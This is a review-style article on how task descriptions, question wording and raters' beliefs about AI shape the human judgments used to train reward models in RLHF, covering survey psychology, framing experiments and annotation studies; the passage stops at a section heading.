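# How Task Framing and Raters' Beliefs About AI Change Human Feedback

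## How human ratings train AI systems, and what raters are told

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems write. These people are called raters, or in many papers annotators or labellers. They pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or mark an answer as breaking a rule. The company uses these judgments to train the next version of the model and to check whether it is better than the last. The best-known training method that uses them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well on a reward learned from human judgments.

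Raters always see answers alongside a description from the requester, the company or researcher who sets the task and pays for it. The description includes a question, usually some criteria, and often a few words about what the work is for. Survey researchers have known for decades that details like these change people's responses. For example, people respond differently when asked if the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked if it should "allow" them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) applies that example to the labelling of training data, and D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth treat RLHF itself as a kind of survey. Researchers know less about how much the description changes judgments of AI outputs, and whether those changes carry over to the trained model. Many of the relevant experiments used students or survey respondents, not people producing training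 data.

### From one choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which gives one data point consisting of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

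In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described what became the standard way of using such choices. They started with GPT-3, a language model trained on internet text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred output. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a higher number for answers raters would be more likely to prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts from customers, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the language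 model to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No human rated answers in this stage, so the raters' opinions affected it only through the reward model's scores.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects choices to scores. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

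Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%.

Training works backwards from the raters' choices to the scores. Researchers adjust the reward model until it makes those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of every 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. If a different task description lowered that to 60 of every 100, the best-fitting gap would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, even though the answers were the same. Adding ten to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can determine only differences in reward.

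The formula includes the prompt and the answers, but not what the requester told the rater. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists what a reward model compresses into a single number, including helpfulness, tone, length, the rater's culture and "whatever the framing of the comparison nudged them toward".

### Comparisons, ratings and rule-violation labels

Raters give their judgments in three main formats, and Ouyang and colleagues collected all of them in one interface. Contractors first gave each output an absolute rating of its overall quality, from 1 to 7. They then gave it rule-violation labels by answering yes or no to questions about whether it contained violent content, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. Finally, they ranked the outputs, and this ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons.

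Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statisticians' survey, says common practice is to train on comparisons between answers and keep ratings as extra information. Many requesters ask raters how much better one answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but then use only which answer the rater preferred. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference available and counted all the others equally.

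The rating format matters for framing because a task description can change one kind of judgment without changing another. Suppose raters learn that a machine wrote all the answers, and they think slightly less of each one equally. Their scores out of 7 drop, but their choices between two answers stay the same because the gap between the answers hasn't changed. Yes-or-no labels change only for answers that were already near the cutoff. Comparisons can still shift, though, if the description makes raters care more about a quality that only one of the answers has.

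### What a task description contains

Companies rarely publish their task descriptions. The buyer and the data vendor agree on long documents full of corner cases and priorities, and Lambert notes that people outside the lab normally never see them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a model behaves as its raters' instructions intended. The descriptions that researchers have published contain up to six things that could affect a judgment:

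- The question. Bai and colleagues asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a second version of the task, where raters tried to provoke bad behaviour, they asked for the more harmful one.
- The criteria. Ouyang and colleagues defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples of each. For close calls they told raters to imagine asking a customer assistant for help with the task, and to pick the output they would prefer to get back. Bai and colleagues mostly left the terms to raters' intuitions, though they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful".
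- The stated purpose. The researchers behind *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) told annotators that their feedback would help improve language models as brainstorming partners for machine learning research.
- What the requester says about the AI, such as its job, its abilities or its orders. In a test of toxic language, OpenAI's raters learned that the models had instructions to continue each sentence in a "respectful, plausible, and non-toxic manner".
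- What the requester says about who wrote the text. The co-scientist annotators knew that both of the research plans before them were AI-generated.
- Signs of who the requester is and what the requester likes. OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and they picked raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The co-scientist team handed out a sample that they had labelled themselves.

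When the description leaves something out, raters have to guess. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output would be inappropriate for a customer assistant.

### Four steps to an answer

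Survey researchers have a standard account of how people answer questions. Roger Tourangeau set it out in the 1980s, in one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues for a project that brought psychologists and survey designers together. The respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment, and report it in the form the survey allows. Any of these steps can go wrong. When researchers ask people whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks, some will think of the current calendar week plus the one before. Others will have merged two similar visits into one memory, or will misjudge how long ago a visit was. Some will remember correctly but leave the visit out because it embarrasses them.

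The question, the criteria and everything around them first affect how raters understand the task. Tourangeau borrows a demonstration from the psychologists Bransford and Johnson, in which a paragraph about arranging items into groups and not doing too many at once makes almost no sense until the reader learns that it is about laundry. A stated purpose can clarify a rating task in the same way. "Which plan is better?" means something different for a brainstorming plan than for a plan that someone will carry out tomorrow. Raters may also settle on an interpretation early and keep it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to follow people as they compared two responses. In about half of the trials they re-read a response, usually the one they went on to choose, but they rarely went back to the prompt. The study tracked the prompt and not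 the instructions, so it gives only a hint that raters keep their first interpretation of the task.

The purpose and the statements about the AI and the author probably have most of their effect during recall. A rater who has just read that an AI wrote a passage may think of invented citations, while one who believes a doctor wrote it may not. At the judgment step, the criteria matter again because they set how much weight each consideration gets. OpenAI's contractors followed researchers' instructions to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, then to reverse that order for the final evaluations. Raters also rely on their beliefs about the AI for facts they have no time to check.

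The response options and signs of the requester's wishes affect the last step, reporting. A rater can call a tie on a five-point scale but not on an eight-point one. Respondents omit things to avoid embarrassment and invent things to avoid disappointing the interviewer. Many people also limit their effort by settling for the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Tourangeau returned to the four-step account decades later in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018) and concluded that it still generated useful research but had neglected these motivational and social sources of error.

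The 1980s paper also discusses the Luce choice rule, under which each option has a value and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total value. Replacing the value with $e^{r}$ gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Tourangeau did not find the rule "an intuitively appealing model" of how people choose survey responses. It treats the values as fixed and the choice as partly random. Tourangeau thought that people with no firm opinion on a topic use the one or two considerations that happen to come to mind, which may differ from day to day.

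### Framing, and preferences made on the spot

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) is the classic demonstration that wording alone can reverse which option most people choose. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose a program that would save 200 people for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

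Saving 200 of 600 and losing 400 are the same outcome, so the programs themselves can't explain a swing of 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets. In their account, people prefer a sure gain but gamble to avoid a loss. They call a person's conception of the options, outcomes and odds a decision frame, which they say depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits.

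Rating tasks seldom compare two descriptions of the same fact, as the disease problem does. "An AI wrote this" and "a nurse wrote this" state different facts, so a rater who reacts to the difference may be reacting to information. The disease problem is therefore good evidence that wording can change choices, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how much of any given change in ratings is a mistake.

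The psychologist Paul Slovic drew a broader conclusion from results like these: people often have no stored preference to look up, so they build one when asked, from whatever considerations are then in mind. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he sides with the third umpire in a baseball joke. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them".

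The evidence most relevant to rating comes from gambles. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, people priced the second bet higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had just chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. Slovic argues that people focus more on the odds when choosing and more on the money when pricing. Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals and succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Rating work is repetitive, but it probably doesn't have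 much feedback or many such penalties. If the parallel holds, companies could get opposite rankings of the same two answers from the same rater, depending on whether they ask for scores or choices.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a good deal of this applies to raters, above all when they make judgments about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but it measures inconsistency in general and cannot show that wording caused it. They also concede that many comparisons, where one answer is plainly better, probably reflect stable preferences. Zuma against Ramaphosa is presumably one of those, unlike a choice between two competent answers to a question about grief.

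### Three kinds of change

When a new task description changes a rater's answer, it may have changed the question the rater is answering, the rater's beliefs about the facts, or what the rater is willing to report. The South African example can illustrate all three.

When one of two answers names the wrong president, a careful rater should choose the correct answer if asked which is more helpful, but the incorrect one if asked which is more harmful. Raters can also answer different questions by accident, because they interpret the same wording differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else.

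Raters can also judge the same answer to the same question differently because of what they believe about the AI. GPT-4 hedged by mentioning its "last update" and advising the user to check. A rater who thinks the model cannot look anything up will see that as honest, while one who thinks it can search the web will see it as a failure to do the job. Both raters want the same thing from an assistant, but they disagree about whether this one can search the web.

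A rater may also find a hedge tiresome but reward it because the instructions suggested that the company likes caution. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. The rating then differs from the rater's own judgment. Laziness can create a larger gap. The co-scientist team caught one annotator using a language model during the pilot, so that annotator's answers may not have recorded a human judgment at all.

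Only some of these changes are errors, depending on what the requester wanted to find out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Raters hired for that purpose apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could label themselves, so instructions that pull them towards the designers' view are appropriate. The same instructions would bias a study of public opinion. A changed belief is an improvement if the new belief is true and relevant, and a mistake if the description misled the rater. Misreporting is nearly always an error, but a rater who likes an answer and marks it down because the rules require it is answering the question they were given, not misreporting.

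The disease problem doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is closest to a changed question, because the two groups understood their options differently, although nobody lied to them or meant to ask them different questions. But anyone who took "200 people will be saved" to leave open what would happen to the other 400 would also have held a different belief.

A reward model's training data records which response a rater preferred but not why. The reason matters because a misread question needs rewriting, a false belief needs correcting, and a rater who is trying to please needs a reason to stop. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that if raters disagree because their values differ, a company might reasonably build models that adapt to different users, but if they disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently, the company should fix the question.

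## The question raters are asked and the standard they are told to apply

People want different things from a chatbot, so when two groups of raters disagree, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the questions they answered. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, addressed this problem with a driving game. They taught all participants the same scoring rules, showed them pairs of short routes, and asked different groups different questions about which route was better. Because everyone knew the rules, a difference between the groups would mostly reflect how they applied them.

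### Two ways to judge a route

In a simple version of the game, a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the trip. Raters usually see only three moves of each trip. They can favour the trip where the vehicle earned more points in those three moves, or the one where it made better choices about where to go.

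*Partial return* measures the points collected. It is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over the moves in a clip $\sigma$:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t$$

*Regret* measures the quality of the driving, as the number of points the vehicle gave up by not driving perfectly. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most points that a perfect driver could still earn from square $s$. In a game without chance events,

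$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{partial return}(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. On route A, it makes three moves, collects a coin and ends up seven moves away. On route B, it drives three squares towards the destination. Each move subtracts one point and the coin adds one, so route A has the higher partial return, at −2 compared with −3 for route B.

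Route B is better when judged by regret. A perfect driver could earn 50 − 6 = 44 points from the start. After route B the vehicle can still earn 47, for a total of 44, so B's regret is zero. After route A it can earn only 43 more, for a total of 41, so A's regret is 3.

The Bradley-Terry formula can use either measure to predict the choices of hypothetical raters who all want the vehicle to earn as many points as possible. With partial return as the score, A leads by 1 point, and 73% of raters should choose it. With regret, where less is better, B leads by 3 points, and only about 5% should choose A.

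The most common training methods for tasks like this assume that raters judge by partial return. If raters judge by regret, they will keep rejecting routes like A, and the algorithm may fit their choices by giving coins a negative value. Researchers can change the formula to match how raters judge, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get raters to answer in a way that fit the existing formula.

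### Three questions about the same routes

In the main wording experiment, one group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would steer people towards judging by partial return. The third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to steer them towards judging by regret. The researchers chose the two steering questions by voting among themselves. The candidates they rejected included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

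Each group had only nine people, and each person judged 50 pairs of routes. The researchers had wanted ten per group, but they struggled to find a tenth person for the decision-making group who could pass the comprehension checks, and they worried that the participant pool was changing while they searched. They discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants, so the results describe only people who understood the game and paid attention.

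Raters asked about immediate outcomes made choices that matched partial return 65.2% of the time, compared with 54.8% in the neutral group, a statistically significant difference. The question about decision-making had no clear effect, with 68.7% of choices matching regret, compared with 69.9% in the neutral group. Raters who got the neutral question already judged mostly by regret, which left less room to increase that share.

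The statistically significant result is less solid than it sounds, because the test counted each pair of routes as separate evidence even though each person supplied about a ninth of a group's answers. Two unusual people could produce most of a ten-point gap. Even raters who were thinking about immediate outcomes tended to favour routes that left the vehicle in a better position, so the question didn't replace one way of judging with another.

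The researchers then learned a reward function from each group's answers, worked out the best driving strategy under that reward, and scored the strategy by the game's true rules. They counted a strategy as near-optimal if it scored more than 90% of the way from random to perfect driving. Both steering questions led to near-optimal strategies more often than the neutral one did.

The improvement for the decision-making question is a little strange, since the wording had barely changed anyone's choices. The researchers judged it by comparing curves, without a statistical test, so it may be noise. The result for immediate outcomes makes more sense, because those answers had moved towards the formula that the algorithm assumed.

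### Stronger ways to steer raters

Changing the question was the weakest of the interventions. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate partial return or regret, had them practice with feedback, and then asked about that measure directly, for example "which path has the highest score so far?" In a separate experiment, they displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen without telling raters to use it. That would be impossible in a real project, because calculating either number requires the reward function that the training is supposed to discover.

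This table gives the share of choices that matched the measure the researchers were aiming for:

| What changed | Target measure | Neutral group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
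| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |

The rows are hard to compare. The experiment with numbers on screen used different participants, different routes and a different question ("Which shows better behavior?"). The trained groups also got a new question, so their results can't be attributed to training alone. Overall, though, telling people exactly what to calculate, or calculating it for them, changed their choices more reliably than a hint in the wording did.

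People trained on regret in the driving game didn't apply it any more than the neutral group when they moved on to a spaceship game. They reported more difficulty focusing than people trained on partial return, and the researchers suspect they were tired. Training on partial return moved people's choices in the intended direction in the driving game, but the rewards learned from those choices were relatively poor. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the partial-return formula, which allows different reward functions to explain the same choices.

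### A question with an unexpected effect

In a follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place on the grid. Once chance is involved, a good decision can turn out badly. The researchers compare it to a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. Regret judges the decision to enter the tunnel. To judge how things turned out, they used another measure, *change in expected return*:

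$$\big[\text{partial return}(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big] - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Without chance events, change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed. With tunnels, which add chance, a vehicle that takes a foolish gamble and lands beside its destination scores well on change in expected return but badly on regret.

The researchers wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge by change in expected return. With ten raters per group, the question didn't move choices significantly towards that measure, but it did move them significantly towards regret. The question meant to get people to judge by regret, which asked which path reflected better decision-making, didn't work here either. Choices matched regret 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the neutral question.

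With so few raters and several comparisons, one surprising result could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had chosen their wording carefully, with a precise mathematical target in mind, and still didn't get the result they expected. Requesters probably shouldn't rely on their own reading of a question to predict how raters will interpret it. They need to test the question on some raters first.

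These results apply only indirectly to chatbots. Most human feedback for language models concerns a single response, and the researchers note that the differences between their measures largely disappear in that case. The differences should matter more when a model works through many steps. For instance, a rater asked only which of two half-finished programming sessions is better might choose the one with more features already working or the one with a design that will be easier to finish.

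### Raters' own opinions or one set standard

The driving game had an official scoring system, but most rating tasks don't, so raters also have to work out whose standard to apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that requesters should decide this before collecting any labels. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks raters for their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks every rater to apply one belief that the requester has written down. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs raters' own beliefs, while a social media company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs raters to apply that policy.

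Both options have drawbacks. To represent what a population thinks about a single post, a requester may need dozens or hundreds of raters. When those raters disagree, it is hard to tell real differences of opinion from carelessness. A majority vote also discards the minority views that the project was meant to record.

When raters share a set standard, their disagreements are more useful, because they mean that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear. But someone has to write guidelines that cover most cases. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let outsiders see and challenge the belief that the data encodes. Outsiders can do this only if the guidelines are published, and AI companies rarely publish theirs.

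They also ran a small experiment with 60 raters, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition of hate speech.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.20 for the group giving personal feelings, 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines, and 0.15 for the control group. The raw percentages of agreement were 74%, 94% and 73%, respectively. These are high even for the two groups with low kappa because raters often match by chance when most posts get the same label. In the personal-feelings group, chance alone would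 have produced about 67% agreement.

Asking about "criteria" therefore did not increase agreement until the researchers explained the criteria in detail. The control group and the personal-feelings group also tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, even when the question sounds official. This matters for RLHF because asking raters to choose the more "helpful and honest" response is much closer to giving them the short definition than the detailed guidelines. Even when high agreement shows that raters shared a standard, that standard may be a bad one.

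### Reporting facts and judging violations

Suppose a building bans large dogs. A company that wants to train a model to enforce the ban could show raters photographs and ask whether each dog breaks the rule. Or it could ask whether each dog is large and work out the violations itself. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking people whether an item has the features a rule bans doesn't produce the same labels as asking them whether it breaks the rule. They invented four codes, one each for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted an item as a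 violation if a participant reported any of the three. Other participants read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 items, and each item received 20 labels under each method.

Answers from people who reported features implied more violations than answers from people who judged violations directly. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Much of the gap came from items people disagreed about. Among meals with disputed features, 63% got significantly different labels from the two groups. People who judged violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features themselves. For example, they were less likely to call a borderline dog "large".

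The gap remained when the researchers told another group what the judgment was for, such as whether the clothes could be worn to an office or school. This tested whether people reporting features had simply known less about the situation, since a skirt can seem short for an office but not for a party. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the violation.

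The researchers suggest that people worry about different mistakes when they describe a photograph than when they judge a violation. While wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes the photograph, wrongly finding a violation may harm the dog's owner. People may therefore give owners the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't vary the consequences of a mistake, so it can't confirm this.

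Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using people's direct judgments of violations as the correct answers. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it does from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

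That test treats direct judgments as correct, so it favours models trained on them. It shows how much worse a model performs when it is trained on one kind of label and used to predict the other. It can't show which group was right about the dogs, and the researchers leave open whether people should establish the facts first or reach a verdict first.

AI companies ask raters both about features and about rule violations. OpenAI's contractors said whether an output contained violent content, while DeepMind's raters, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, judged whether answers broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". If people judge chatbot answers as they judged meals and dogs, a company that infers rule violations from feature labels will end up with a stricter model than its raters would have wanted. But the meal and dog experiments used small classifiers trained on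 invented codes, and the gap between the two kinds of judgment varied a lot from code to code, so the numbers probably won't transfer to chatbots.

### Whose judgment the rater is giving

Even with clear criteria, raters may not know whether to give their own judgment or predict someone else's. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne describes three roles a rater could have.

- **Extension.** Raters stand in for the designers, as OpenAI's contractors did. If a designer disagrees with a rater, the designer can simply overrule the label.
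- **Evidence.** Raters help the designers find something out. It may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or it may be what a community thinks. The designers should take an unexpected answer seriously because the rater may know something they don't.
- **Authority.** Raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, as members of a representative group. Their answers count because of who they are, even if they can't show that they are correct.

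Coyne gives examples of questions that suggest each role. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension. Asking whether most people would find an output offensive suggests that raters are providing evidence about a community, and asking whether it is true "given what you know" suggests that they are providing evidence about a fact. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all gives raters something more like a vote.

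The right way to handle the answers also depends on the raters' role. Removing raters who often disagree with the designers is sensible under extension, but it defeats the purpose if the raters are supposed to represent the public. If a company wants to know what a community finds offensive, it should keep the percentage who said yes, because reducing a 55–45 split to "offensive" would hide how divided the community is.

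Coyne thinks different questions call for different roles. Designers can reasonably decide whether their chatbot sounds excited or neutral, but for a medication dose they need evidence from people who know about medicine. Coyne thinks authority is a better fit for deciding whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Coyne therefore recommends separate rating tasks for separate qualities. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the results.

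Many real instructions leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor could take this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. If different people choose different roles, the data will mix them, which might help explain why raters so often disagree.

Coyne's account is plausible, but Coyne offers no experiment to support it and calls for research on how instructions affect raters. The hate speech experiment provides a little evidence for a slightly different account, because its control group seemed to rely on their own opinions and not on a mixture of roles. If that is typical, companies that give vague instructions may be collecting the personal opinions of whoever they hired without intending to.

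### Instructions that ask for personal opinion

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between chatbot responses that Meta collected from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The instructions began with "Personal Opinion Only" and continued, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Raters were to rank responses by how well the responses fitted their own preferences, values and interests, and to avoid being swayed by news articles or social media.

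The researchers contrast this with the "external rubric", a list of things a good answer should do, which they say people often have to follow when they produce so-called preference data. In one of their examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers comfort from the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time. Under Meta's instructions, a religious rater who likes the first response should choose it. But if a rubric said that answers shouldn't assume the user is religious, the same rater should choose the second, even if it seems cold.

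Meta's quality checks were mostly consistent with its instructions to raters. The researchers couldn't treat disagreement as a sign of bad work, so they included test items where only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, a request for a science essay might return one essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. Auditors also read raters' explanations of their choices. The researchers removed more than 350 people for failing several checks, but not for having unusual preferences.

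Asking raters for their personal opinion is only useful if the options let them express it. Zhang and colleagues found that when they sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Telling the model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. These figures are approximate because the responses were classified by an AI judge that was right about four times in five on this dimension, but the increase is still large enough to matter. If all four responses to the grieving user are secular, a rater who wanted a religious one can follow the instructions perfectly and the data still won't show that preference.

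The instructions show what Meta wanted from its raters, but they don't prove that the raters provided it. Nobody seems to have tested the "Personal Opinion Only" instruction by having another group rate the same responses without it, and people can find it hard to forget that a technology company is paying them.

### When a changed answer is a mistake

A rater who picks route A for immediate outcomes and route B for decision-making has understood both questions, so it would be unfair to call the difference a bias. If there is a mistake, the requester made it, and more careful raters wouldn't fix it. For example, an algorithm that assumes partial return will produce wrong results from accurate answers about decision-making. Similarly, a company that collects labels for features and then deploys a model to punish violations has asked a reasonable question but used the answers for something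 else.

Whether training raters succeeds depends on what their feedback is for. In their training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues told some raters that the better route was always the one with the higher score so far. When asked how often they agreed with this rule, these raters gave an average answer of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), yet about three quarters of their choices followed it. The training worked for the researchers because they wanted choices that fitted a formula, but it would have spoiled the data for a study of which routes people liked.

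The case for bias is stronger when two questions are interchangeable. The researchers' shortlist for the driving game included "Which path shows better decision-making?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" It is hard to think of a good reason to answer those differently, so a requester who gave them to similar groups and got different results would have found an effect of wording alone. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports a test of this kind, on violation and compliance, that found no significant difference. The layout of a task can matter too, as *Annotation Sensitivity* showed by arranging the same questions differently on the screen.

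The dog case is harder to classify. The code defined a violation entirely by the dog's features, so anyone who thinks a dog is large should also think it breaks a ban on large dogs. On that view, the raters were inconsistent as a group. But "large" has no exact boundary, and it isn't obviously irrational to draw the line elsewhere when someone might lose their pet. A building manager who wants a model that copies human leniency should ask raters about violations, but if the manager wants the same cutoff for every dog, it's probably better to give raters a maximum weight than to ask whether each dog is large.

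## Telling raters that their answers will train an AI

A requester can give raters the same question and criteria but tell them different things about how their answers will be used. A choice between two responses might train a new model, test a finished one or go into a research paper. Most of the evidence on whether this knowledge changes people's choices comes from games played for small sums of money. Games leave out most of what makes rating hard, but they let researchers calculate how much money each choice cost the player.

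### Turning down money to teach a machine

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

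Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people play this game differently when they know an AI will learn from them. They analysed the choices of 213 people recruited online. The 110 people in the training group read that their responses would train an AI, which they would encounter in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. The 103 people in the control group knew about the follow-up session but read nothing about training.

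Everyone then played 24 rounds as the responder, half of them with a partner described as another participant and half with an AI. In each round, their partner offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. Before each offer, the training group saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and a webcam icon stayed in the corner of the screen while they decided.

The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair. The training group rejected more unfair offers than the other group did, and the test statistics suggest a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ significantly on fair offers. Whether the offer came from a person or an AI also made no significant difference.

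As the paper's title suggests, participants gave up money, but very little. At the end, the computer picked one of the 24 rounds and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if the computer picked that round, and less than a cent on average. The bonus was due to rise to 15% in the follow-up session, so a participant who taught the AI to make better offers could even have earned more overall.

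The second experiment tested whether people were making that calculation. In it, 127 people trained an AI that they would meet themselves, 107 trained one that only other participants would meet, and 101 served as controls. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The prospect of better offers from their own AI therefore can't explain much of the effect. Treiman and colleagues mention that a subtler form of self-interest could explain it, because people may have trained the AI well for strangers in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them.

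In this experiment, unlike the first, the training groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers classed as fair. The difference seems to come from $4 offers. A $6–$4 split isn't equal, so people with a strict idea of fairness might well reject it. The groups accepted higher offers equally often, which suggests that the training groups hadn't simply become more willing to reject any offer.

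The webcam makes both experiments harder to interpret. Unlike the controls, the training groups knew their answers would train an AI and saw a picture of a webcam in every round. People who feel watched may care more about looking principled, and some participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped to see fairness. The second experiment doesn't rule out either explanation, because both of its training groups saw the webcam.

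### When training stops, and when fairness costs more

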